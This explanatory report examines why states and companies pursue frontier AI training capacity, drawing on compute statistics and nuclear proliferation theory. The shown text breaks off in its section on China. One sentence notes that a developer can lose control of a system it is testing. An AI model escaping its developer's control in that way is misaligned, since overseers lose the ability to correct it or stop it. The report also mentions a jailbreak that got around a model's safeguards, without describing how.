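# Why States and Companies Seek or Forgo Frontier AI Training Capacity, and How External Threats Affect the Choice

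## What is frontier training capacity, and who has it?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. Frontier training capacity is the chips, electric power, money, research staff and know-how that an actor needs to train such a model without another actor's permission. In late 2026 only a few companies, most of them American, come close to having all of these. Other companies and nearly all governments must choose whether to join them, rely on them or stay out. Threats from rivals and promises from protectors can change that choice.

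The "without permission" condition is hard to meet. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, concludes that not even the United States and China can be fully self-sufficient in AI, because their supply chains are too entangled. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Frontier training capacity is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on who could stop an actor's next training run and how soon the stop would take effect.

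### What training takes

An AI model of this kind is a neural network whose learning is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. To train it, a developer feeds text and other data through the network in batches, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the network predicts the data better. Later rounds use worked examples from experts and reward the model for solving tasks, and the finished product is a file of the resulting weights.

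Frontier training requires an enormous amount of arithmetic, done on specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates trends in AI, and most public figures on the subject come from it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that by 2025 the largest installations held more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. "Compute" usually means the computing power used to train and run a model. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, a well-known Nvidia chip, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

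OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over time in units of electric power, so its figures give the clearest view of the scale. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough to supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

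Developers use only part of their computing capacity for training, and only part of that for the run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and other developers show the same pattern. A newcomer who budgets for only one successful run leaves out the many experiments a team needs to learn how to make a run succeed, which together use more compute than the run itself.

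That knowledge is held by people. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data, in part because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. The paper favours a joint programme of mid-sized economies, and cites as encouraging that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. However, a researcher's birthplace is a poor guide to where she would move, and the chips many of these people work with are now in America. Data is less of an obstacle, because most of what developers use is public. The rest is expensive expert labelling, which companies generally pay for and keep.

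Chips have been the scarcest input in 2026, and money alone is not enough for a buyer to get them ahead of others. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as the limit on how fast anyone can add compute, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has still risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

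### Training, running and owning a model

When people say a country or company "has" AI, they may mean any of three capacities, which often belong to different actors.

A country can be well equipped to run AI models but unable to train them, because the two tasks differ in cost and hardware. Training requires a large concentration of chips for weeks or months, and its high cost is the same whether the model later serves a thousand people or a billion. The cost of running a model (inference) grows with use, and the chips can be spread across many sites. Abecassis and colleagues base their case for pooling on this difference, because several states can share the cost of training a model while each pays for its own use. Inference also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing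 power grew 2.6-fold.

Owning a model means holding its weights and the right to decide who may use them. A customer who uses a model over the internet has neither. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", anyone with enough chips can run a copy. The developer cannot take that copy back, though its licence may still bind the user. For example, Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses.

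A company that owns a model may own hardly any of the chips used to train and run it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that when Microsoft serves OpenAI's models from its own cloud, OpenAI shares in the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. The same analysis reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), built a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1 to train its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site, and part of a second one, to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

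Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 positions and compare where firms have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough to show that a government controls the activity. Likewise, a national total of chips is not enough to show that the government controls them.

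### A scale of choices

The table ranks an actor's options from training at the frontier to abstention, and lists what an outsider could still withhold under each.

| Position | What the actor does | What others could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Train at the frontier | Trains models that match the best | New chips, rented data centres |
| Train some way behind | Trains its own general models, months or more behind the best | New chips, rented data centres |
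| Keep latent capacity | Holds the means to start a frontier programme fairly quickly, and does not start one | New chips; rivals may also hire its staff |
| Host others' data centres | Supplies land, power and often capital to foreign operators | The operators and their chips |
| Buy access | Uses a foreign developer's model over the internet | The service itself, at once |
| Use open-weight models | Runs a published model on chips it controls | Later releases; the present copy stays |
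| Abstain | Makes little or no use of advanced AI | Nothing directly |

The rows are not ordered by how easily a supplier could cut off access. Users of open-weight models are further from the frontier than buyers of the best closed model and have weaker models, but a supplier cannot cut them off as easily. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by about three months on certain capabilities and by more than six months overall. They expect governments to press developers not to publish weights once models become dangerous enough.

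Most actors fit several rows at once. The United Arab Emirates trains its own models, invests in foreign AI and hosts data centers. Its largest project, Stargate UAE, is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are due to operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). The UAE may not be able to use all of the cluster against American wishes, even though it will be on Emirati territory. Kazakhstan, which has cheap electricity and an investment deal of up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, also hopes to host data centers. Outside the United States, China and Europe, developers have announced very large sites totaling almost 24 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, though projects of this size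 are often scaled back or delayed.

Latent capacity is the hardest row to fill with examples. Europe has researchers, money and some public supercomputers, including Germany's 24,000-chip Jupiter, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each. By comparison, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A large cloud company that already has the chips and engineers fits the description better than any European state. Latent capacity in AI also declines unless its owner keeps buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so an owner who bought no chips that year ended it with a third of its former share.

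Many governments say they want "sovereign AI". Chatham House defines this broadly, as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. A narrower definition is more useful here: AI that a state can keep using, and partly shape, even if a foreign supplier or government objects. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed one with dedicated public compute, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) counts only 32 countries that host AI-specific data centres. It also notes that technology firms now sell "sovereignty as a service", meaning local clouds and hardware bundles that appear to give countries autonomy but deepen their dependence.

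### Who stands where in late 2026

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to October 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draw on customs records. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates. The report says China has about 18% of the chips by number, but that they are weaker, partly because of American export rules.

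The United States certainly has more AI compute than China, but the exact ratio is not known. The common claim that the United States has 75% and China 15% comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters, which used a dataset covering only 10–20% of world capacity. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an essay from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while the customs-based shares imply about seven times. Customs records count chips by the country they arrive in, regardless of who owns them, so a count by owner could give quite different results. Smuggling makes China's total more uncertain still. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate equal to about a third of all the compute in the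 country.

Five US firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Compute use is distributed differently. Epoch AI estimates the compute of five leading developers as follows.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
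| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is uncertain, and the developer with the most compute does not necessarily have the best model. The figures are also dated. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at five to six gigawatts each by the end of the year, about three times OpenAI's level in the table. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other work such as recommending social media posts. The owners of a good deal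 of other hardware could therefore in principle use it for training, if they had the staff and a reason to do so.

China's developers rank just behind these five. They include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, and most of them publish the weights of their best models. Across dozens of tests, those models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. The gap is small given the difference in hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. Chinese developers also depend on foreign chips and on data centres abroad, and the US government sharply restricted their access to those data centres in November 2026, according to Miller's *The chip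 war's next battleground*. On a strict reading of "without permission", then, only part of the capacity China uses to train near the frontier is its own.

A chart by Dror Poleg shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of the notable models in Epoch's database. France's Mistral trains general models that approach the frontier at much lower cost. No middle power (a state with substantial resources that cannot match the United States or China in AI on its own) has a developer in the leading group.

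### Pressures from outside

Three kinds of outside pressure bear on these choices, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A state faces a military threat when a rival might use force against it, or when AI might make a rival much stronger in war. Such a state has reason to want the capability for itself or a protector that has it. Hosting data centres offers little defence and may create new targets, since they are large, immobile and visible from space.

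A supplier, or its government, can coerce a customer that depends on it by threatening to withhold models or chips unless the customer gives something in return. Kazakhstan faces a mild form of this pressure. Within a few weeks in mid-2026, it joined Pax Silica, the American group for AI supply chains, and became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has since made clear that Pax Silica members cannot be trusted partners while they take a substantive part in rival initiatives, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

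A government can also cut off foreign users without trying to extract anything from them, as the US did in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and the model was offline by Friday because the US Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting access from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States. The apparent trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. For a state planning for this risk, the supplier's motive matters less than how easily the supplier can cut off access.

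AI built by others can do harm even when no hostile government is involved. Criminals can use a capable model to break into hospitals or banks, and a developer can lose control of a system it is testing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about leaps in AI's cyber capability. Training a frontier model does not prevent attacks by other models, though access to a good one may help defenders find their weak points before attackers do. Some states have sought rules instead. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that a group of 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models in autumn 2026.

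Two kinds of promise can ease these pressures. A security guarantee is a patron's promise to defend another state. A patron is a stronger state that protects a weaker one or supplies it with a capability. An access guarantee is a promise that a state or its firms may keep using a foreign supplier's frontier models or chips. The Emirates have something close to an access guarantee, since they get American chips in return for accepting export controls and limits on work with China. An ally with a firm security guarantee may still have no assurance that it will be able to use next year's best model.

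Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening to punish it or by making it likely to fail. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. A state might be tempted to attack early if it fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. People who take that prospect seriously are usually thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them.

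## What does the spread of nuclear weapons suggest about who builds and who holds back?

Nuclear weapons offer the longest record of states deciding whether to build a costly technology that others want to deny them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and a tenth, South Africa, built them and later dismantled its arsenal. More than a dozen others ran programmes with a military side and gave them up, while most states never started one.

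Need alone does not explain which states build nuclear weapons. West Germany stood on the front line of the Cold War and never built a bomb, while France, in the same alliance and further from the Soviet army, did. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) offer an explanation for both cases. They argue that the outcome depends on how what a state wants interacts with what other states will let it have, and that most scholars have studied only one or the other.

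### Willingness and opportunity

On their account, a state builds the bomb only if it has both willingness and opportunity. A state is willing if it expects the bomb to add more to its security than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if its rivals cannot credibly threaten to attack the programme before it succeeds. Attacking always has a downside for the attacker, so the threat is credible only when living with a nuclear-armed opponent would be worse. Rivals rarely need to carry out or even voice a credible threat, because the target state sees the danger and gives up.

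States become willing to build nuclear weapons only when they feel threatened. Debs and Monteiro find no state that acquired the bomb without believing that it was in grave danger. By the 1980s Brazil had mastered the technology for making weapons-grade material, and its leaders wanted the prestige that came with it, but Brazil had no serious enemy and never built a weapon.

A state with strong conventional forces needs nuclear weapons less than a weak state does, because those forces already protect it. But it is also harder to stop from building them, because it can inflict heavy losses on anyone who attacks its nuclear programme.

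A powerful ally also has two opposing effects. If it reliably protects all of a state's interests, the state has no reason to build nuclear weapons. But the ally also makes rivals wary of attacking, so a state that doubts its ally's promises can work on a bomb while the alliance still shields it.

Debs and Monteiro therefore expect only two kinds of state to build the bomb, both of them gravely threatened. One has no patron but is strong enough to deter an attack. The other has a patron but doubts the patron's protection or has aims the patron does not share.

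Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, measure strength with a standard index of national capability that combines population, industry and armed forces. They divide each state's score by its rivals' score in the three years before it got the bomb or gave up, so 1 means parity. The table shows six of the 31 programmes on their list.

| Programme | Power relative to rivals | Nuclear-armed ally | Outcome |
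|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | 0.55 | None | Built |
| Iraq, 1972–91 | 0.07 | None | Stopped |
| Taiwan, 1967–77 | 0.05 | United States | Stopped |
| Pakistan, 1972–90 | 0.18 | United States | Built |
| West Germany, 1957–58 | 0.22 | United States, Britain | Stopped |
| South Korea, 1959–76 | 1.65 | United States | Stopped |

The Soviet Union was a strong state without a patron. In this theory, a state is strong if it can make an attack too damaging for the attacker, which it can do even when it is much weaker. From 1945 the United States alone had the bomb, and some senior American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could get one. The Soviet score was only about half the American one, but that was enough to make a war very damaging for the United States, and the Soviet Union became a nuclear power in 1949.

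Iraq was weak and had no patron. It faced threats from Iran, Israel and later the United States, so it had as good a reason to want the bomb as any state in the table. Its rivals stopped it with air strikes, sanctions and finally an invasion. Israel and the United States have since bombed nuclear facilities in Iran (Allison and Herzog 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*), another state that Debs and Monteiro class as weak and isolated.

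Taiwan was even weaker relative to its rival, but it had American protection. After China tested a bomb in 1964, Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, unsuccessfully asked President Johnson to attack the Chinese programme. Taiwan began its own programme in 1967 and sped it up in the early 1970s, when the United Nations expelled it and President Nixon began his opening to Beijing. Each American step towards China gave Taiwan more reason to want a bomb, but Taiwan still depended on the United States for its defence, and Washington used that dependence to make it stop in 1977. Taiwan tried again in 1987, after the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, and gave up within a year or so.

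Pakistan was in a similar position and got the bomb. It faced a much stronger India, and in the 1980s it had moderate American support that it did not expect to last. Because it doubted the support would last, it still wanted a bomb, and the support protected it while it pursued one. The United States could in principle have threatened to abandon Pakistan, as it had threatened Taiwan. But a patron has little leverage over a weak client when it needs the client for something more urgent, and in those years the United States wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

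### Threats and promises from a patron

The theory also predicts which tools a patron can use, which Debs and Monteiro divide into sticks and carrots. The sticks include inspections, supply limits and sanctions, all backed by the threat to withdraw protection. They work on a client that could not finish a bomb if the patron left. A client strong enough to continue alone can ignore them, so the patron must either offer carrots, in the form of more protection such as troops, weapons and public pledges, or accept a new nuclear state.

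This helps explain why France built nuclear weapons and West Germany did not. A German bomb would have alarmed the Soviet Union so much that the United States feared being drawn into a war, and it pressed West Germany hard to stay non-nuclear. The Soviet Union was less alarmed by a French bomb, and both superpowers let France go ahead. The French government wanted a foreign policy more independent of the United States, which no American guarantee could have provided.

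The theory fits the evidence less well than its neat logic suggests. Israel scores only 0.13 against its neighbours, below Pakistan, so by that measure American threats should have stopped it from building the bomb, but they did not. The index counts people and steel, and is a poor measure of how well an army fights. South Africa scores 7.17 against Angola, its one listed rival, yet Debs and Monteiro treat it as gravely threatened because the Soviet Union backed the new governments in Angola and Mozambique. They may be right, but they made that judgement already knowing that South Africa had built the bomb. Almost any government that spends heavily on a secret weapon will have left documents about the dangers it faced, so the claim that no state builds without a grave threat is easier to support than it sounds.

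### Politics, prestige and independence

The best-known alternatives come from three models that Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, set out in the mid-1990s. Debs and Monteiro refine one of them, the security model. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the country, such as scientists who want funding, officers who want a larger role or politicians who want votes. In the norms model, states build or abstain because of what they think a modern and respected state does. A state could show its greatness by building a bomb in 1960 and its good standing by signing a treaty against it a generation later. Debs and Monteiro quote Sagan as accepting that most cases "are best explained by the security model".

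More than one model can apply to the same decision. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) re-examines Pakistan, usually said to have built weapons for security, and France, usually said to have built them for prestige, and finds the same three conditions in both decisions. It argues that South Africa and Egypt, which had reasons to keep or build an arsenal, each lacked at least one of these conditions. Four cases are too few to show that every condition is necessary, especially since a historian can find some desire for prestige and some domestic ambition in most large state projects.

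Etel Solingen argues that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would isolate them, while leaders who want a closed economy are drawn to it. Jacques Hymans looks at leaders' psychology and expects those who combine fear of an enemy with intense national pride to push for a weapon. Maria Rublee attributes restraint to the spread of norms against nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Debs and Monteiro dispute all three accounts. They reply to Solingen that Egypt, Iraq and Libya all had inward-looking governments and never got the bomb, to Hymans that a leader's fears must partly reflect actual enemies, and to Rublee that six of the nine present nuclear states had armed themselves before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

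These replies explain which states finish better than they explain which states start. Debs and Monteiro say they set out to explain acquisition. Yet their own list includes Argentina and Brazil, which spent decades and a great deal of money on nuclear technology without a rival that could justify a bomb. Monteiro and Debs attribute Argentina's programme mainly to a wish for national autonomy, and then to a wish for secure energy and economic development. Neither country acquired a weapon, but both acquired much of the means to make one. A state's motives for starting matter a good deal when the technology is useful well short of a bomb.

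### Do guarantees restrain allies?

Statistical work broadly supports the view that protection reduces states' desire for nuclear weapons. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines an analysis of many cases with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It concludes that security guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

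South Korea is good evidence because the American guarantee changed while the enemy stayed the same. In 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to do more for their own defence, and South Korea, fearing that American troops would leave, seriously considered building a bomb. It dropped the idea after the United States strengthened its commitment again. South Korea was stronger than the North by the index, so on Debs and Monteiro's theory the United States would have needed to reassure South Korea as well as threaten it.

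It is less clear which parts of a security guarantee keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. According to Debs and Monteiro, Dan Reiter found in 2014 that stationing American troops in a country had no effect on its nuclear status, while stationing American nuclear weapons there made it less likely to seek its own. However, case histories of South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s describe fear of American troop withdrawals as a major reason for both countries' nuclear programmes. Both findings could be true, because an ally may learn much more about America's commitment from a sudden plan to withdraw troops than from their presence over decades.

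Some scholars think the threat to withdraw a security guarantee restrains allies more than the guarantee itself does. Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that the United States stopped West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons by making American protection conditional on nuclear restraint. Debs and Monteiro also attribute the German outcome to coercion. If they are right, some of the restraint attributed to guarantees in statistical studies comes from allies' fear of losing them. The effect of protection is hard to separate from the effect of threatening to withdraw it, because a patron can make that threat only if it provides some protection.

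Of the 31 nuclear programmes on Monteiro and Debs's list, 18 were in states with a nuclear-armed ally, and eight of those produced a bomb. Ten were in states with rivals but no such ally, and only two of those, the American and the Soviet, produced a bomb. The other three were in states with no identifiable rival. These figures don't show that alliances cause proliferation, because the list leaves out every protected state that never started a programme, and those states are the alliances' main successes. But the figures are consistent with the idea that an alliance makes a protected state harder to stop by force once it has decided to build.

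Statistics have another weakness, since patrons do not give security guarantees at random. The United States has often made its firmest promises to the allies it most feared would build nuclear weapons, which makes guarantees look less effective than they are. It may also have been most willing to loosen its promises where it saw little risk that an ally would build them.

A survey avoids this problem by asking the same people about different situations. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy officials and experts from sixteen European members of NATO rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons. The average was 1.9 on a scale of 1 to 5. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined the United States abandoning their country unconditionally, and to 2.18 when they imagined an American threat to do so unless their country spent more on defence. Most named the American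 alliance as the main reason their government was not seeking a bomb. Support rose as the theory predicts, but only modestly, and even the highest average indicated opposition. The respondents' answers also had no consequences, and they may think differently after a real withdrawal.

The timing of a patron's withdrawal may matter too. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* finds some link between alliances and proliferation in the Cold War cases, and identifies an abrupt, unilateral American retreat as the greatest concern. Even with a firm guarantee, an ally may fear that its patron will drag it into a war.

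A patron does not always want its allies to forgo nuclear weapons. In 2026, American experts are debating "friendly proliferation," roughly the idea that Washington would accept or even welcome some allies having them. *Friendly Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the idea to the 1950s, when strategists asked whether separate British and French arsenals would make Soviet planning harder. An ally's decision to build therefore depends partly on whether its patron objects.

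### A simple decision rule

The pieces can be put together in a short formula. It is an invented illustration, taken from no source, and the numbers in it are made up. A state builds if

(1 − g)T + E > K + aW

T is the security value of the capability to a state with no protection, and g is the share of the state's security need that a patron covers, from 0 to 1. E is the capability's economic and prestige value. K is the cost of building it, a is the chance of attack or punishment, and W is the loss if that happened. The left side is what the state gains by building, and the right side is what it must spend or risk.

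Suppose T is 60, E is 20, K is 50 and W is 100. The table shows four states that differ only in their protection and in how likely others are to attack or punish them.

| State | g | a | Gain | Cost and risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable patron | 0.8 | 0.1 | 32 | 60 | Forgo |
| Doubtful patron | 0.2 | 0.1 | 68 | 60 | Build |
| No patron, weak | 0 | 0.4 | 80 | 90 | Forgo |
| No patron, strong | 0 | 0.1 | 80 | 60 | Build |

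The first two rows differ only in how much of the state's security need a guarantee covers. With 80% covered, the state gains 12 in security and 20 in other benefits, and this total of 32 is well below the 60 it would spend or risk. With 20% covered, the security gain rises to 48, which brings the total to 68, and the state builds. In the third row the state has no patron. It has more to gain from the capability than in either of the first two rows, but its rivals are four times as likely to attack, so it holds back. This is how Debs and Monteiro explain why weak, isolated states so rarely get the bomb.

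A state is indifferent between building and not building when its guarantee is g = 1 − (K + aW − E)/T. With the numbers in the first two rows, g is one third, so a patron that covers more than a third of the need can prevent the build. The result is very sensitive to E. If E were zero, the state would not build even without protection, since its gain of 60 would only equal its cost and risk. If E were above 60, it would build even with a perfect guarantee.

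The formula greatly simplifies the decision by putting safety, money and pride on one scale and treating building as a single yes-or-no choice. The value of g depends on what the state believes its patron will do, which may differ from what the patron has promised. The variables can also change together. A patron that leaves reduces g and may raise a, and a patron that threatens to leave is also a source of punishment. Solingen's and Hymans's theories would mainly bear on E and T, because leaders judge how much trade is worth and how much there is to fear.

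### Where AI differs from the bomb

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is commercial. A nuclear arsenal brings in no revenue, so in most nuclear cases E consists of prestige and some useful civilian technology. A frontier AI model can earn money from its first day. Allison and Herzog, writing about whether AI will make it easier to build nuclear weapons in secret, point out that developers improve general-purpose models at mathematics, coding and science because each improvement widens the market. These improvements also bring some military uses, even if no one sought them. When E is large, an actor may build even without an enemy, and a promise of defence may not dissuade it. The finding that only threatened states build is therefore one of the least likely to carry over to AI.

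Commercial motives could also make some builders easier to discourage. Debs and Monteiro argue that demand for nuclear weapons hardly responds to price, because even a few bombs add so much to a state's chances of survival. Restricting supplies then raises the cost without stopping a determined state. An investor who wants a return on an AI model has less reason to persist when costs rise. A government that wants the same model for its defence may be more likely to persist, as a state seeking nuclear weapons would.

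AI also has no clear threshold. A test explosion shows that a state has the bomb, although even nuclear dates can be uncertain. Monteiro and Debs put Pakistan's acquisition in 1990, eight years before its first test. But nuclear programmes have a physical bottleneck, because producing uranium or plutonium fit for a weapon generally requires large plants that outsiders can detect. Allison and Herzog explain that monitors concentrate on this stage because a state can do the final assembly in small laboratories.

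Large AI data centres are visible too, but a rival cannot tell from the outside what the chips are doing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to look into both a state's military secrets and its commercial ones to tell them apart. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe a rival's AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do.

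This makes the nuclear terms for states' intentions harder to apply to AI. Allison and Herzog borrow political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hedge, by building up civilian technology and putting off the decision on a weapon; states that hide a weapons programme; and states that sprint openly for a bomb. Hedging is close to the latent capacity described in the first section. A state with large data centres and good engineers may look as if it is hedging when it only wants to sell cloud services, and a company racing to release a better chatbot may look as if it is sprinting. Rivals that misread these signs could respond to a programme that has no military purpose.

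Private ownership is another problem for the analogy. Debs and Monteiro's theory is about states weighing their own security, and governments ran the nuclear programmes they studied. Companies own most frontier models and most of the chips. A company has little T of its own, so it builds when E exceeds K + aW, and a security guarantee to its government doesn't change that. Sagan's domestic politics model may be more useful here than it was for the bomb. Nuclear scientists who wanted a programme had to persuade a government to pay for it, whereas a large AI developer can start with investors' money and lobby later. To account for private ownership, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards for distinguishing military systems from civilian ones. They expect companies to join to get government contracts and access to markets.

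AI also goes out of date faster than nuclear weapons. A small nuclear arsenal can protect a state for decades with upkeep and some modernisation. A frontier model is overtaken within months, and its developer must keep adding chips to stay level with rivals. K is therefore a recurring cost, and an actor must repeatedly decide whether to build. A patron or rival that fails to prevent the first model will have more chances to influence the next one. A state that holds back for a few years may fall much further behind the leaders, although published models may let it catch up cheaply to where the leaders were some months earlier.

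Finally, a foreign customer can rent AI and use it every day for its own purposes, whereas an ally under the American nuclear umbrella relies on the United States to use its weapons on the ally's behalf. The formula should therefore count only the extra value of owning a model over renting one. Suppose renting would give the state with the doubtful patron 15 of the 20 it could gain economically from its own model. Owning then adds only 5, the total gain falls from 68 to 53, and the state no longer builds. But if it thinks there is an even chance of losing access, it can expect only 7.5 from renting. Owning now adds 12.5, and the total of 60.5 is just enough to make it build. An event such as the American cut-off of June 2026 therefore matters to this calculation even for a state that trusts its ally to defend it.

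Nuclear history has few cases of a supplier withdrawing something a customer was using, and the closest one concerns fuel. In 1977 and 1978 the US Congress passed laws that barred supplies of enriched uranium to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Monteiro and Debs, Argentina, which had not signed the treaty, responded by starting a secret enrichment programme. The plant came to light in 1983 and was working towards uranium enriched to about 20%, enough for reactors but well below the 90% needed for weapons. Argentina had no serious nuclear rival and, on their reading, no plan for a bomb. It joined the non-proliferation system in 1995, after settling its nuclear relations with Brazil and moving closer to the United States.

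## Why do the leading powers and companies keep building?

Almost every state that built nuclear weapons had an enemy it feared. Fear is also part of the case for building frontier AI, along with military use, economic growth, profit and prestige. What might change a builder's mind depends on its mix of motives. A government that fears a rival's lead might slow down if it could be sure the rival had slowed down too, but that assurance would not remove a company's profit motive.

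Public statements are weak evidence of motive, because people with commercial reasons to build also gain from talking about security. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out, for example, that OpenAI has argued that limits on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America in a race against China. Actions are better evidence, though they are often consistent with several motives.

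### The United States

US government bodies increasingly describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, with the Manhattan Project as its model. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The goal of the race is less clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor races to AGI only if reaching it first is the main aim of its decisions about frontier AI. A race needs an end point, and they note that nobody speaks of a race for GDP, which has none. A government that wants the largest AI industry and the best-equipped army may spend just as much without racing in this sense. In 2025, they did not think a race to AGI was under way.

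Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly judged that the Manhattan Project idea had not yet had much influence on American military and industrial policy. They thought Washington mainly wanted a general technological lead over China. The Action Plan supports that reading in one respect, since it encourages companies to publish open-weight models. A government convinced that the first AGI would dominate the world would be unlikely to encourage this, because its rival's engineers could download the models that lead up to AGI.

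Other American actions suggest fear. The government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in June 2026 it cut off foreign users' access to a leading model within days of its release. Both steps suggest that the government thinks frontier AI must be kept from the wrong people. But a country might take them either to defend a broad economic and military lead or to win a race to AGI, so they don't show which the United States is doing.

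### China

China's government has declared that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. A desire for prestige or economic growth would explain this goal just as well as fear of an American AGI would.

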